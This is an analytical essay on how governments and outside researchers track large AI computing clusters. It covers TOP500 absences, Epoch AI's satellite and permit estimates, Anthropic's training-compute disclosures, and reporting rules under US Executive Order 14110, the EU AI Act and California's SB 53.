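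Reinsch, the official in charge of the controls, argued that the visits disrupted banks, insurers and telephone companies and brought "no improvement to national security". In *High Performance Computers*, its report to Congress on the 1998 controls, the Commerce Department doubted that the controls could achieve their purpose, because fast computers were spreading so widely. It also reported that licences for Tier 3 countries routinely took more than 90 days.

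GAO's main evidence in favour of the notices was that they had led officials to require licences for sales to nine buyers of concern that had previously received computers without one. Commerce replied that these were only 2.61% of such earlier exports, but GAO still thought they showed that the process was working.

GAO had the better argument about the notices. Officials learned from them about sales they might otherwise have missed, and the paperwork was light. The Federal Register (2001) estimated 15 minutes per notice, or about 235 hours for all 938, although finding out who a buyer really was could take much longer. A notice would probably have stopped the Silicon Graphics sale, because the company had dealt with the laboratory under its official name. It might not have stopped IBM's subsidiary, which was hiding the real user and could have named Ofort instead.

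Critics had a stronger case against the visits, which could reveal that a computer had moved, as with the distributor, but not what a stationary computer was calculating. In the title of a 2004 report, the Government Accountability Office similarly described visits for all goods with military and civilian uses as providing "Limited Assurance". Visits were also scarcest in China, where Washington had most to learn. By January 1999 officials had seen three American high-performance computers there. The House committee concluded that the country was using such machines for nuclear weapons work, but admitted that information on how China used them was limited.

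## AI clusters: missing from the list, estimated from outside

Export controls do not apply to clusters that American companies build in the United States. Owners can choose to submit these clusters to the TOP500, but few owners of the largest AI clusters do.

TOP500 reported that its November 2026 list had 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and the same ten leading machines as in June. The fastest newcomer, HANGANG, at a South Korean research institute, ranked 12th. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the combined speed of all 500 machines as 19.57 exaflop/s, 4.4% more than in June. That is about 9% a year, whereas the total had been growing by about 40% a year since 2018.

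ServerNews concluded that the market for such systems has matured. The list's organisers thought that growth had moved to "AI factories", or data centers built for AI, and from *capability* systems, which put a whole machine to work on one hard problem, to *capacity* systems, which do many jobs for many users. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, quotes their remark from the technology magazine Network World and adds two estimates from Epoch AI. The AI computing power installed each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The organisers' explanation is better because demand for large computers is not flat, and most of the new hardware belongs to companies that do not submit it to the list.

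The exception in the top ten is Microsoft's Eagle, which TOP500 lists at No. 7 with 561.2 petaflop/s. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) gives its core count as 2,073,600. TOP500 counts the 132 processing units inside each H100 as cores, and Eagle has 12 CPU cores for every H100, so an outsider can divide the total by 144 to deduce that Eagle has 14,400 H100s.

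Today's largest AI site has about 80 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. On the same day, Epoch AI described this as 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that xAI started. By that estimate, Colossus 2 would have about 1.16 million H100-equivalents.

Private clusters would probably lead the list even on its own 64-bit test. Eagle achieved about 39 teraflop/s per H100 on LINPACK. At that rate, 56,000 H100s would match LineShine, the Chinese machine in first place, and about 500,000 would match all 500 systems combined. The first Colossus, in Tennessee, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, so Colossus would have reached 7.8 exaflop/s if it ran as efficiently as Eagle.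 Larger clusters are usually less efficient, but Colossus would still have beaten LineShine at a third of that speed.

### Why companies stay away

Pilz and colleagues attributed companies' absence from the list to the cost of running the benchmark and the risk of informing competitors. For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and fills 80% of that memory, as TOP500 recommends. The problem would then have about 28 million equations and take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or 65 minutes at Eagle's speed per chip. If the company could otherwise rent out each chip for $2 an hour, the run would cost it a little over $200,000.

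A good score needs many trial runs, however. At the same price, a week of tuning on the whole cluster would cost about $34 million, plus the engineers' time. That $34 million is about 0.5% of the cluster's purchase price, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at $7 billion for Colossus. A company racing to train its next model might well refuse to spend a week this way. But cost does not explain every absence. An entry would cost almost nothing for owners who already run LINPACK while testing a new system, yet some of them still do not submit the result, as The Next Platform pointed out in November 2025.

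Secrecy explains more of the absences from the list. A full entry gives the type of chip, the network, the installation date and enough detail to calculate the number of chips. A rival could use these to judge when the company will be able to train a larger model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing the company's training compute has a competitive downside. It adds that AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

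Companies also protect their research findings in this way. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it was confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions were not specifically about clusters, but they show how a developer weighs disclosure when it expects competitors to read the report.

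Microsoft revealed little by submitting Eagle, because it entered only part of a larger system. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for xAI's absence, since its founder, Elon Musk, has posted about both Colossus sites on social media. The TOP500 used to be the main place to boast about a computer, but AI companies can now get attention by announcing a number of chips, without running a benchmark or giving anyone the output to check.

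The test is also a poor fit. Google's TPUs and similar chips devote nearly all their circuits to low-precision arithmetic, so a large TPU cluster could do badly on LINPACK and still be excellent for training. HPL-MxP accepts lower precision, but it too solves linear equations, and a customer who wants to train a model would learn little from the score. The mismatch cannot be the main reason for companies that use Nvidia's H100 to stay off the list, because that chip handles 64-bit numbers well. In November 2026, 291 of the 500 listed systems had accelerators, the class of chip that includes the H100.

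China Telecom, a large cloud provider, did enter a machine in November 2026. ServerNews describes it as a cloud system with Hygon processors, the first on the list since 2018. The US government had put a Hygon-linked company on its Entity List in 2019, so China Telecom accepted a risk that other Chinese owners had avoided.

### Collecting what owners announce

Because so many owners were absent from the ranking, Pilz and colleagues built their dataset from information that owners had made public. They searched with Google's API, checked existing lists of supercomputers and looked for more systems by hand. Their most useful sources were company announcements, TOP500 entries with many accelerators, and Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. For each system, they looked up its chips, start date, reported speed, owner and location.

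The dataset includes 501 systems that started up between 2019 and February 2025. The team used another 225 older systems to judge which machines were the largest in 2019. They calculated growth rates from 57 systems, each among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when it started, and shares by country and type of owner from 470 systems. Companies' share of total performance doubled in six years because their leading machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%.

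The team estimated the dataset's coverage by comparing its total with estimates of AI chip production and sales. The dataset covered about 10% of all AI chips ever produced, measured by performance, and about 15% of those held by the largest companies. Coverage was higher, at about half, for the systems used in the 25 largest known training runs.

Any method that starts from announcements will undercount companies that disclose little about their systems. Google, for example, uses its TPUs internally and rarely publicises where it installs them, so the dataset contains few of them. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the totals, because they depend on the largest systems, which are the hardest to keep secret. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is also broadly representative, but they cannot be sure because their dataset covers only a tenth of the chips.

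One number in the paper is wrong. The main text puts Colossus at over 50 times the speed of Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that led in 2019. A footnote gives 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for Colossus and 3.5 × 10^19 for Summit, a ratio of less than six. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraflop/s:

27,648 × 1.25 × 10^14 ≈ 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The footnote's figure for Summit is therefore ten times too high. With the corrected figure, Colossus is about 57 times as fast as Summit, as the main text implies.

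Even a 57-fold gain over six years is much less than the nearly 300-fold gain that the paper's headline growth rate of 2.5-fold a year would have produced. The leading machine's speed grew about 1.9-fold a year. Both rates can be right, because the headline rate comes from a line fitted through all the top-ten systems, and the team notes that several large machines of 2017 and 2018, built mainly for science, were well above that line. Anyone planning around the growth of the largest AI computer should know which rate they are using.

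Owners often publish the number of chips in a machine but not its power consumption, so Pilz and colleagues calculate the power:

power = number of chips × power per chip × 2.03 × building overhead

The factor of 2.03 accounts for the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Building overhead accounts for cooling and other losses. Each H100 can draw 700 watts, so the 200,000 chips in Colossus need 140 megawatts. Multiplying by 2.03 gives 284 megawatts for all the computing equipment. A building overhead of about 1.1 brings the total to about 310 megawatts, close to the 300 in the paper.

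The estimate depends heavily on the last factor. Epoch AI's current default for companies other than the big cloud providers is 1.4, which would raise the estimate for Colossus to about 400 megawatts. Nobody can tell from the number of chips which value is correct.

### Satellite images, fans and permits

Announcements are a weak source for sites that companies build in stages, because a press release may give the planned size and readers may mistake it for what is already running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a switch, for this reason, from collecting statements to checking construction through satellite images and permits.

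The search often starts with a news story. In one case Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. Its researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County and found a large patch of recently cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution satellite images are good enough to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better.

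Local permits provide details that satellite images don't show. Backup generators burn diesel, so a builder usually needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough generators to carry a site's full load, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites. Where generators cover only part of the load, an estimate based on them alone would be too low.

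For most sites the cooling equipment gives the best estimate of current power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

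For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity from a satellite image was within 1% of the figure calculated from a permit. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which gives an estimate of 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which equals 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

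The cooling system also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so its capacity is between the IT power and the power of the whole building. Epoch AI assumes that a Google building needs 1.2 times its IT power at peak. The IT power of the Omaha building should therefore be between 175 and 211 megawatts.

The last step is to convert power into computing capacity. If the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner had bought about a quarter earlier. It then divides the IT power by the power per chip and by a factor that accounts for other equipment, which is 1.74 for many servers. At that factor, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and 1,000-watt chips would hold about 57,000 chips. If the inferred chip type is wrong, the estimate of computing power will be wrong too.

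### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77% and 118% of the figures available for comparison, such as those based on a known number of chips. But the researchers adjusted the model after seeing these comparisons, so the range describes how well the model fits cases they already knew. The manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Epoch AI's broader margin, a factor of 1.4 for 80% of its estimates, is a better guide for a new site.

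That margin is wide enough to change the ranking. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated IT power at 1,037 megawatts for New Carlisle, 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for Stargate Abilene. With a margin of a factor of 1.4, New Carlisle's power could be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, a range that includes the other two estimates. New Carlisle is the most likely leader by power, but Colossus 2 could well be ahead.

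The largest mistake that Epoch AI describes was misidentifying the rooftop cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The team at first took the air-cooled units for evaporative towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size. The error was easy to catch because it was so large, but an error of, say, 30% would probably have gone unnoticed.

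The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data center because the building has no obvious fans outside, even though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Estimates for such buildings have to come from permits, company statements or counts of chips.

Using several independent sources improves an estimate more than any refinement of the model. Epoch AI had six for Stargate Abilene, including company reports and its own cooling and chip calculations. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

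Epoch AI's forecasts are harder to get right than its estimates of existing clusters. In November 2025 it predicted that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The Horinger comparison implies about 1.16 million a year later, some 17% less, though December remained. Epoch AI also expected Fairwater to be fully operational in September 2027, but now expects the Wisconsin site to be complete in the second quarter of 2028. Publicly funded machines such as Aurora were also delayed, but their delays could be measured against published contract dates.

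Looking at buildings has greatly increased coverage:

| Dataset | Date | Systems or sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 501 systems | 10 to 20% |
| Epoch AI, data centers | November 2025 | 13 sites | About 15% |
| Epoch AI, data centers | September 2026 | 86 sites | 44% |

Thirteen sites made up about as large a share as 501 systems had eight months earlier, because the largest sites had grown so much. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of its coverage had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many AI chips exist. Most of the uncovered compute is probably in data centers below 100 megawatts, which are harder to notice.

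### Huawei's site at Horinger

A Chinese AI data center is the hardest test for this approach, since its owner may have reason to fear American attention and local permits may not be online. Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, covers a data center that Huawei equipped with its own Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The researchers estimate that it has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. They used satellite images, the cooling model, company disclosures and information about chip availability and efficiency, and do not list permits among their evidence.

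Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity. By these figures, Colossus 2 has about 2.6 times as much computing capacity per watt. The difference comes almost entirely from the chips, which satellite images don't show. If Huawei had filled the buildings with recent Nvidia chips, the images would look the same and the estimate of computing capacity would be far too low. Epoch AI's conclusion about China's disadvantage therefore depends as much on its knowledge of the chip market as on the images.

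Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 the site's power will roughly double, to 351 megawatts, while its computing capacity will rise by only about three quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. This would mean that the new space holds less efficient chips, or fewer chips per megawatt. The study also mentions an unconfirmed second phase that could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

Epoch AI calculates the $6.4 billion cost estimate for Horinger from the site's power, so the estimate is not separate evidence. It multiplies every site's power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever the hardware, which gives about $6.5 billion for 170 megawatts. Huawei may have paid a quite different price for chips it designs itself.

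The study still improves on what outsiders knew about Tianhe-3 and OceanLight, whose speeds they learned mainly from research papers and private conversations. It did not require Huawei to run a benchmark or take part. Leaving a machine off the TOP500 therefore hides less than it did in 2021, at least for machines large enough to need their own buildings.

### Company accounts and chip sales

Publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts, which in the United States they file with the securities regulator. These accounts include spending on buildings and equipment. A company risks prosecution if it misstates that spending, but not if it misstates a chip count in a press release. Epoch AI added up this spending for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle. In June 2026 it reported that their combined spending was on course to exceed the cash from their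 operations by the third quarter.

At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, each $10 billion of spending would pay for about 260 megawatts of AI data center. This gives a rough ceiling on how much a company can be building, so site estimates that add up to far more must be wrong. Company accounts don't show spending on particular sites. They combine AI data centers with ordinary ones, and in Amazon's case with warehouses. Companies also spend the money months or years before a site runs at full capacity, and spending on a site that an AI developer rents appears in the owner's accounts.

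Chip sales provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Outsiders therefore know more about the growth of Google's fleet from its supplier than from Google. That quarter's shipments came close to the 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the 13 sites combined that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025.

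People can estimate coverage only because sales figures give the total that the known sites should add up to. Those figures do not show where a chip went after the sale. Nobody in this chain has to report where a chip goes if it stays in the United States, whereas sellers once had to notify the US government before shipping a 2,000-MTOPS machine to India.

### From a building to a model

Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs reach 40% of peak speed. At that rate, a run using all 1.16 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 would perform 10^26 operations in about 30 hours and about 7 × 10^27 in 90 days. An outsider who knows only the size of Colossus 2 therefore cannot tell whether a model trained there used 10^26 operations or 70 times as many.

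Most data centers also do several jobs at once. Epoch AI notes that their owners can divide them among users and run tasks in parallel, and much of the work is answering customers' requests rather than training models. Epoch AI also estimated that the leading developers together, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Dividing a national total among these developers would therefore overstate what they have.

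In December 2026, Anthropic, which has records of the compute it used, provided a rare check on outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

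*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks, as well as the earlier stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The post also quotes Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less". Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thought Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably had.

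The likeliest reason for the overestimates is that outsiders assumed a better model must have needed much more compute. McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. Outsiders who see only the finished model cannot easily tell those gains from gains due to more compute.

Anthropic had some interest in the claim, since a small figure makes its researchers look efficient. But McCandlish said publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively, and he also backed a lower legal threshold for training compute that he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The statement is probably accurate, but it gives an upper limit for most of the models and an exact figure for none.

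If it is right, small clusters matter more than their size suggests. On paper, Eagle, which has been on the public list since 2023, could perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days, so it could have trained most of the 2026 Claude models in that time or less. By the formula of Pilz and colleagues, its equipment would need only about 20 megawatts. Epoch AI generally tracks American sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, so it would not look for a cluster this small. backslashN drew a similar conclusion about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring the largest clusters, and worried that unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous.

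Kaplan wrote the article in reply to a competitor. The previous month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published how well his company's successive models predicted text after the first stage of training, and Kaplan published the same measure for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had also included a snapshot of how the company divides up its computing power. Companies that keep such figures from one another can evidently publish them when they see a reason to, and a rival's disclosure may be one.

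An earlier correction became public almost by accident, when Willison (2025) quoted a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in March 2025. Anthropic had contacted Mollick after he published an article, to tell him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two statements are consistent. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 35 million H100-hours in 8-bit arithmetic, or about $70 million at $2 an hour. A run costing half as much would have used about 5 × 10^25 operations, or fewer if Anthropic trained in 16-bit. Both of Anthropic's corrections, 21 months apart, were downward, and outsiders had no permit or satellite image from which they could have learned this.

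## Legal duties to report AI clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. Officials would have received directly from owners the information that Epoch AI estimates from images of cooling fans. The department was still working on the detailed rule when the next President revoked the order.

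### The 2023 order and the 2024 rule

The department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) restated the order's two reporting duties. Companies that developed, or showed an intent to develop, *dual-use foundation models* had to report their training plans, who held the finished models, how they protected them, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order defined these models as general systems with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if it trained no models.

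The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce therefore had to explain why defence manufacturers needed AI. It argued that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software would have to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply them and whether the models were reliable and secure. The same law bars Commerce from publishing companies' answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

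Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this survey a pilot. Neither that announcement nor the proposed rule gives the number of companies surveyed or any of their answers. Because Commerce chose companies based on their model development, it may not have surveyed those that only owned clusters.

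The rule proposed in September 2024 would have replaced the survey with regular notices. A company would have had to email the bureau by the middle of January, April, July or October if it was doing, or planned to do within six months, either of the following:

- train any AI model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, whose machines were joined by data center links faster than 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

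The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. After its first report, a company would have had to keep filing until it had told the bureau in seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

These duties covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. The duties would therefore have applied to an American company's cluster in Norway.

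The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range given that it had surveyed the likely companies eight months earlier. It may have wanted to protect confidential answers, although it did not give that reason. It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. In 1998, a seller of computers to India or China needed an estimated 15 minutes per notice, but each notice only had to describe a single sale.

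The proposed rule was vaguer about clusters than about models. It listed the topics that the bureau's questions had to cover. Apart from a general item on safety and national security, these all concerned models: training activities, ownership of the finished model, protection against theft, and test results. The list omitted the cluster's location and total computing power, which the order had specifically requested, but it was only a minimum, so the bureau could still have asked for them.

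Officials could still have matched clusters to training runs, which outsiders usually cannot do. At New Carlisle, for example, Amazon would have reported the cluster and Anthropic any training run above 10^26 operations, both to the same office. The six months' notice would have been less useful, because a large data center takes longer than that to build. Someone watching satellite images might have known about a site before the bureau did, though not which chips the owner had ordered.

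### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The proposed threshold of 10^20 operations per second did not specify a precision. An Nvidia H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the number of chips an owner could have without reporting depended on which precision the bureau meant.

| Precision | Peak operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed to exceed 10^20 |
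|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.979 × 10^15 | 50,531 |
| 16-bit | 9.895 × 10^14 | 101,062 |

The bureau did settle two similar questions. It excluded the speedup from skipping zeros. Counting that speedup would have halved both numbers of chips. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations.

The rule's wording can support either precision. It counted "integer or floating-point operations", and the H100's integer arithmetic is 8-bit, which favours the lower number of chips. But it also measured the maximum "for AI training", and in 2024 most developers probably still trained in 16-bit. The same bureau's chip export rules already used a unit that avoids this problem, total processing performance (TPP), which gives an H100 the same score at either precision. A threshold of 800 million TPP would have meant 50,531 H100s.

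The ambiguity mattered for xAI's Colossus cluster. In September 2024, the month of the proposed rule, Elon Musk announced that xAI had started up the cluster with 100,000 H100s. Its capacity was almost twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic but about 1% below it in 16-bit arithmetic, at 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second. xAI could have concluded in good faith that it had nothing to report, at least until it added more chips.

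The network condition might also have let some owners avoid reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the order's original figure as 100 Gbit/s, which the proposed rule tripled to 300 Gbit/s. H100 clusters commonly give each chip a 400 Gbit/s link and would still have met the condition. Many clusters of the previous generation of Nvidia chips used 200 Gbit/s and would not have met it. The machines only had to be "transitively" connected, meaning that if A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster. An owner could have avoided the definition by dividing a site into smaller groups with slow links between them, but this would have made it harder to train one large model across the whole site.

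The two thresholds are reasonably consistent. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of peak, would need 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Microsoft's Eagle is far below the cluster threshold at either precision, yet it could complete such a run in about 100 days. The developer would then have had to report the training run, though Microsoft would not have had to report the machine.

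Several known American sites would exceed the threshold today if each counts as a single cluster. Colossus 2, with about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus exceed it several times over on either reading, and the first Colossus has about twice as many chips as even the 16-bit reading requires. A cautious estimate for New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene assumes that they have only as much computing capacity per megawatt as Huawei's Horinger site, whose chips are much less efficient. They would still have the equivalent of about 490,000 and 390,000 H100s, respectively. Oak Ridge's Lux, with roughly 10,000, would fall below the threshold. Horinger is outside American jurisdiction, but its 81,000 H100-equivalents fall between the two readings.

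Satellite images do not show whether one network links a whole site. But the owner of Colossus 2 would have to split it into at least 23 separate networks to stay under the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic, which would defeat much of the purpose of building it.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists Order 14110 among the actions it revokes, and the President's letter to the Speaker of the House that March gives the same order number and date. Ansari instead names Executive Order 14179 as the revoking order, probably because it came three days later and told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order.

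Public comment on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, so Commerce had just over three months to finish it before the order was revoked. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished that November, and Commerce never finalized it.

The Defense Production Act gave the department its power to collect information, and revoking the order did not remove that power. A future President could order another survey without Congress, and a later one could stop it just as quickly. The 1998 notices for computer exports were harder to end because Congress had written them into a defence act.

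Ansari argues that Executive Order 14110 showed that governments can administer reporting based on computing power, but this is only partly right. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to a handful of companies, but it never ran the quarterly system, never had to decide whether 100,000 H100s were over the threshold, and never published anything that would let outsiders judge the answers. Ansari acknowledges that nobody has tested how accurate or complete such reports would be if companies tried to evade the requirement.

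### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its reporting duty on the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that puts it on the European market, wherever that company is based. The provider must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used for training, such as the number of operations, along with the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. On request, it must give this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also publish a summary of its training data, but it does not have to publish a compute figure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines was due to follow a year later.

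Heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations. Ansari explains that the Act presumes models above this threshold to have "high impact capabilities", so their providers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is not dangerous. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A listed model would probably have passed 10^25 operations, though the Commission can also add models for other reasons.

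The European threshold covers training runs on quite small machines. At 40% of peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million H100-hours, which is about five months on 1,000 chips or ten days on Eagle. A rule that applied only to large clusters would not cover the 1,000-chip machine.

Ansari criticises the 10^25 threshold as static, since the training compute of leading systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Export thresholds became outdated in much the same way. But raising this one to 10^26 would have removed most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the presumption, if Jared Kaplan's account of their training compute is right. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold in response to better algorithms as well as faster hardware, so the Commission could also lower it.

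Ansari's more basic objection is that the EU, the United States under the 2023 order, and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported about themselves. None of them had an independent technical way to check a reported total or find an unreported run. Cloud companies have records that would help, because they already log each customer's chip types, chip-hours and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Ansari also cites research in which software identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Those tests did not involve customers trying to disguise their work, and a developer that owns its cluster has no cloud provider whose records could be checked.

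Separately, the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires annual reports on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Owners and operators report floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, waste heat and the share of renewable energy, among other things. The first reports under the Commission's detailed rules were due in September 2024. The data goes into a European database. The Commission publishes totals for each country and for the whole EU, but keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential.

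The power formula of Pilz and colleagues implies that 500 kilowatts is enough for about 350 H100s and the equipment around them. The directive therefore covers almost any cluster that matters for AI, as well as many data centers that contain no AI chips. The reports are designed to measure energy efficiency, and operators do not have to state the number or type of AI chips they have. An official trying to find Europe's largest AI cluster could use the database to find the largest data centers, but would still have to ask operators which chips they contained.

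### Britain and other countries

Britain has no comparable duty. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, an approach that Ansari says avoids the problem of outdated thresholds. As with the TOP500, though, participants can withdraw at any time, and Britain would then have no other legal way to get the information.

Legal duties on AI developers are rare elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. The study covered risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, so it does not rule out a duty to report hardware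 in one of these countries. But such a duty is unlikely where developers are not required to test their models.

The gap also exists because these governments mostly deal with models that companies train in other countries, where the governments cannot license the developer or inspect the cluster. Schwab and colleagues note that France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train their own models, but estimate that both companies' training runs fall below 10^26 operations.

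### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main American law on advanced AI developers now in force. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as filling a void left by Congress, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced systems. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about each new such model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

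The law does not require developers to publish information about their training compute or clusters. A developer must calculate its training compute to find out whether the law applies, but does not have to tell anyone the result. If it concludes that its models are below the threshold, it files nothing, and the state cannot easily tell whether the calculation is correct.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026. Both states use revenue only to decide which developers count as large, whereas the federal draft would have exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. That would have left a gap in coverage, because a well-funded new company could pay the roughly $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations before it had much revenue.

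CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that states have continued to pass AI laws even though the Trump administration has prioritized dismantling burdensome regulation. The administration issued an order on a national framework in December 2025 and sent legislative recommendations in March 2026.

### Asking about electricity

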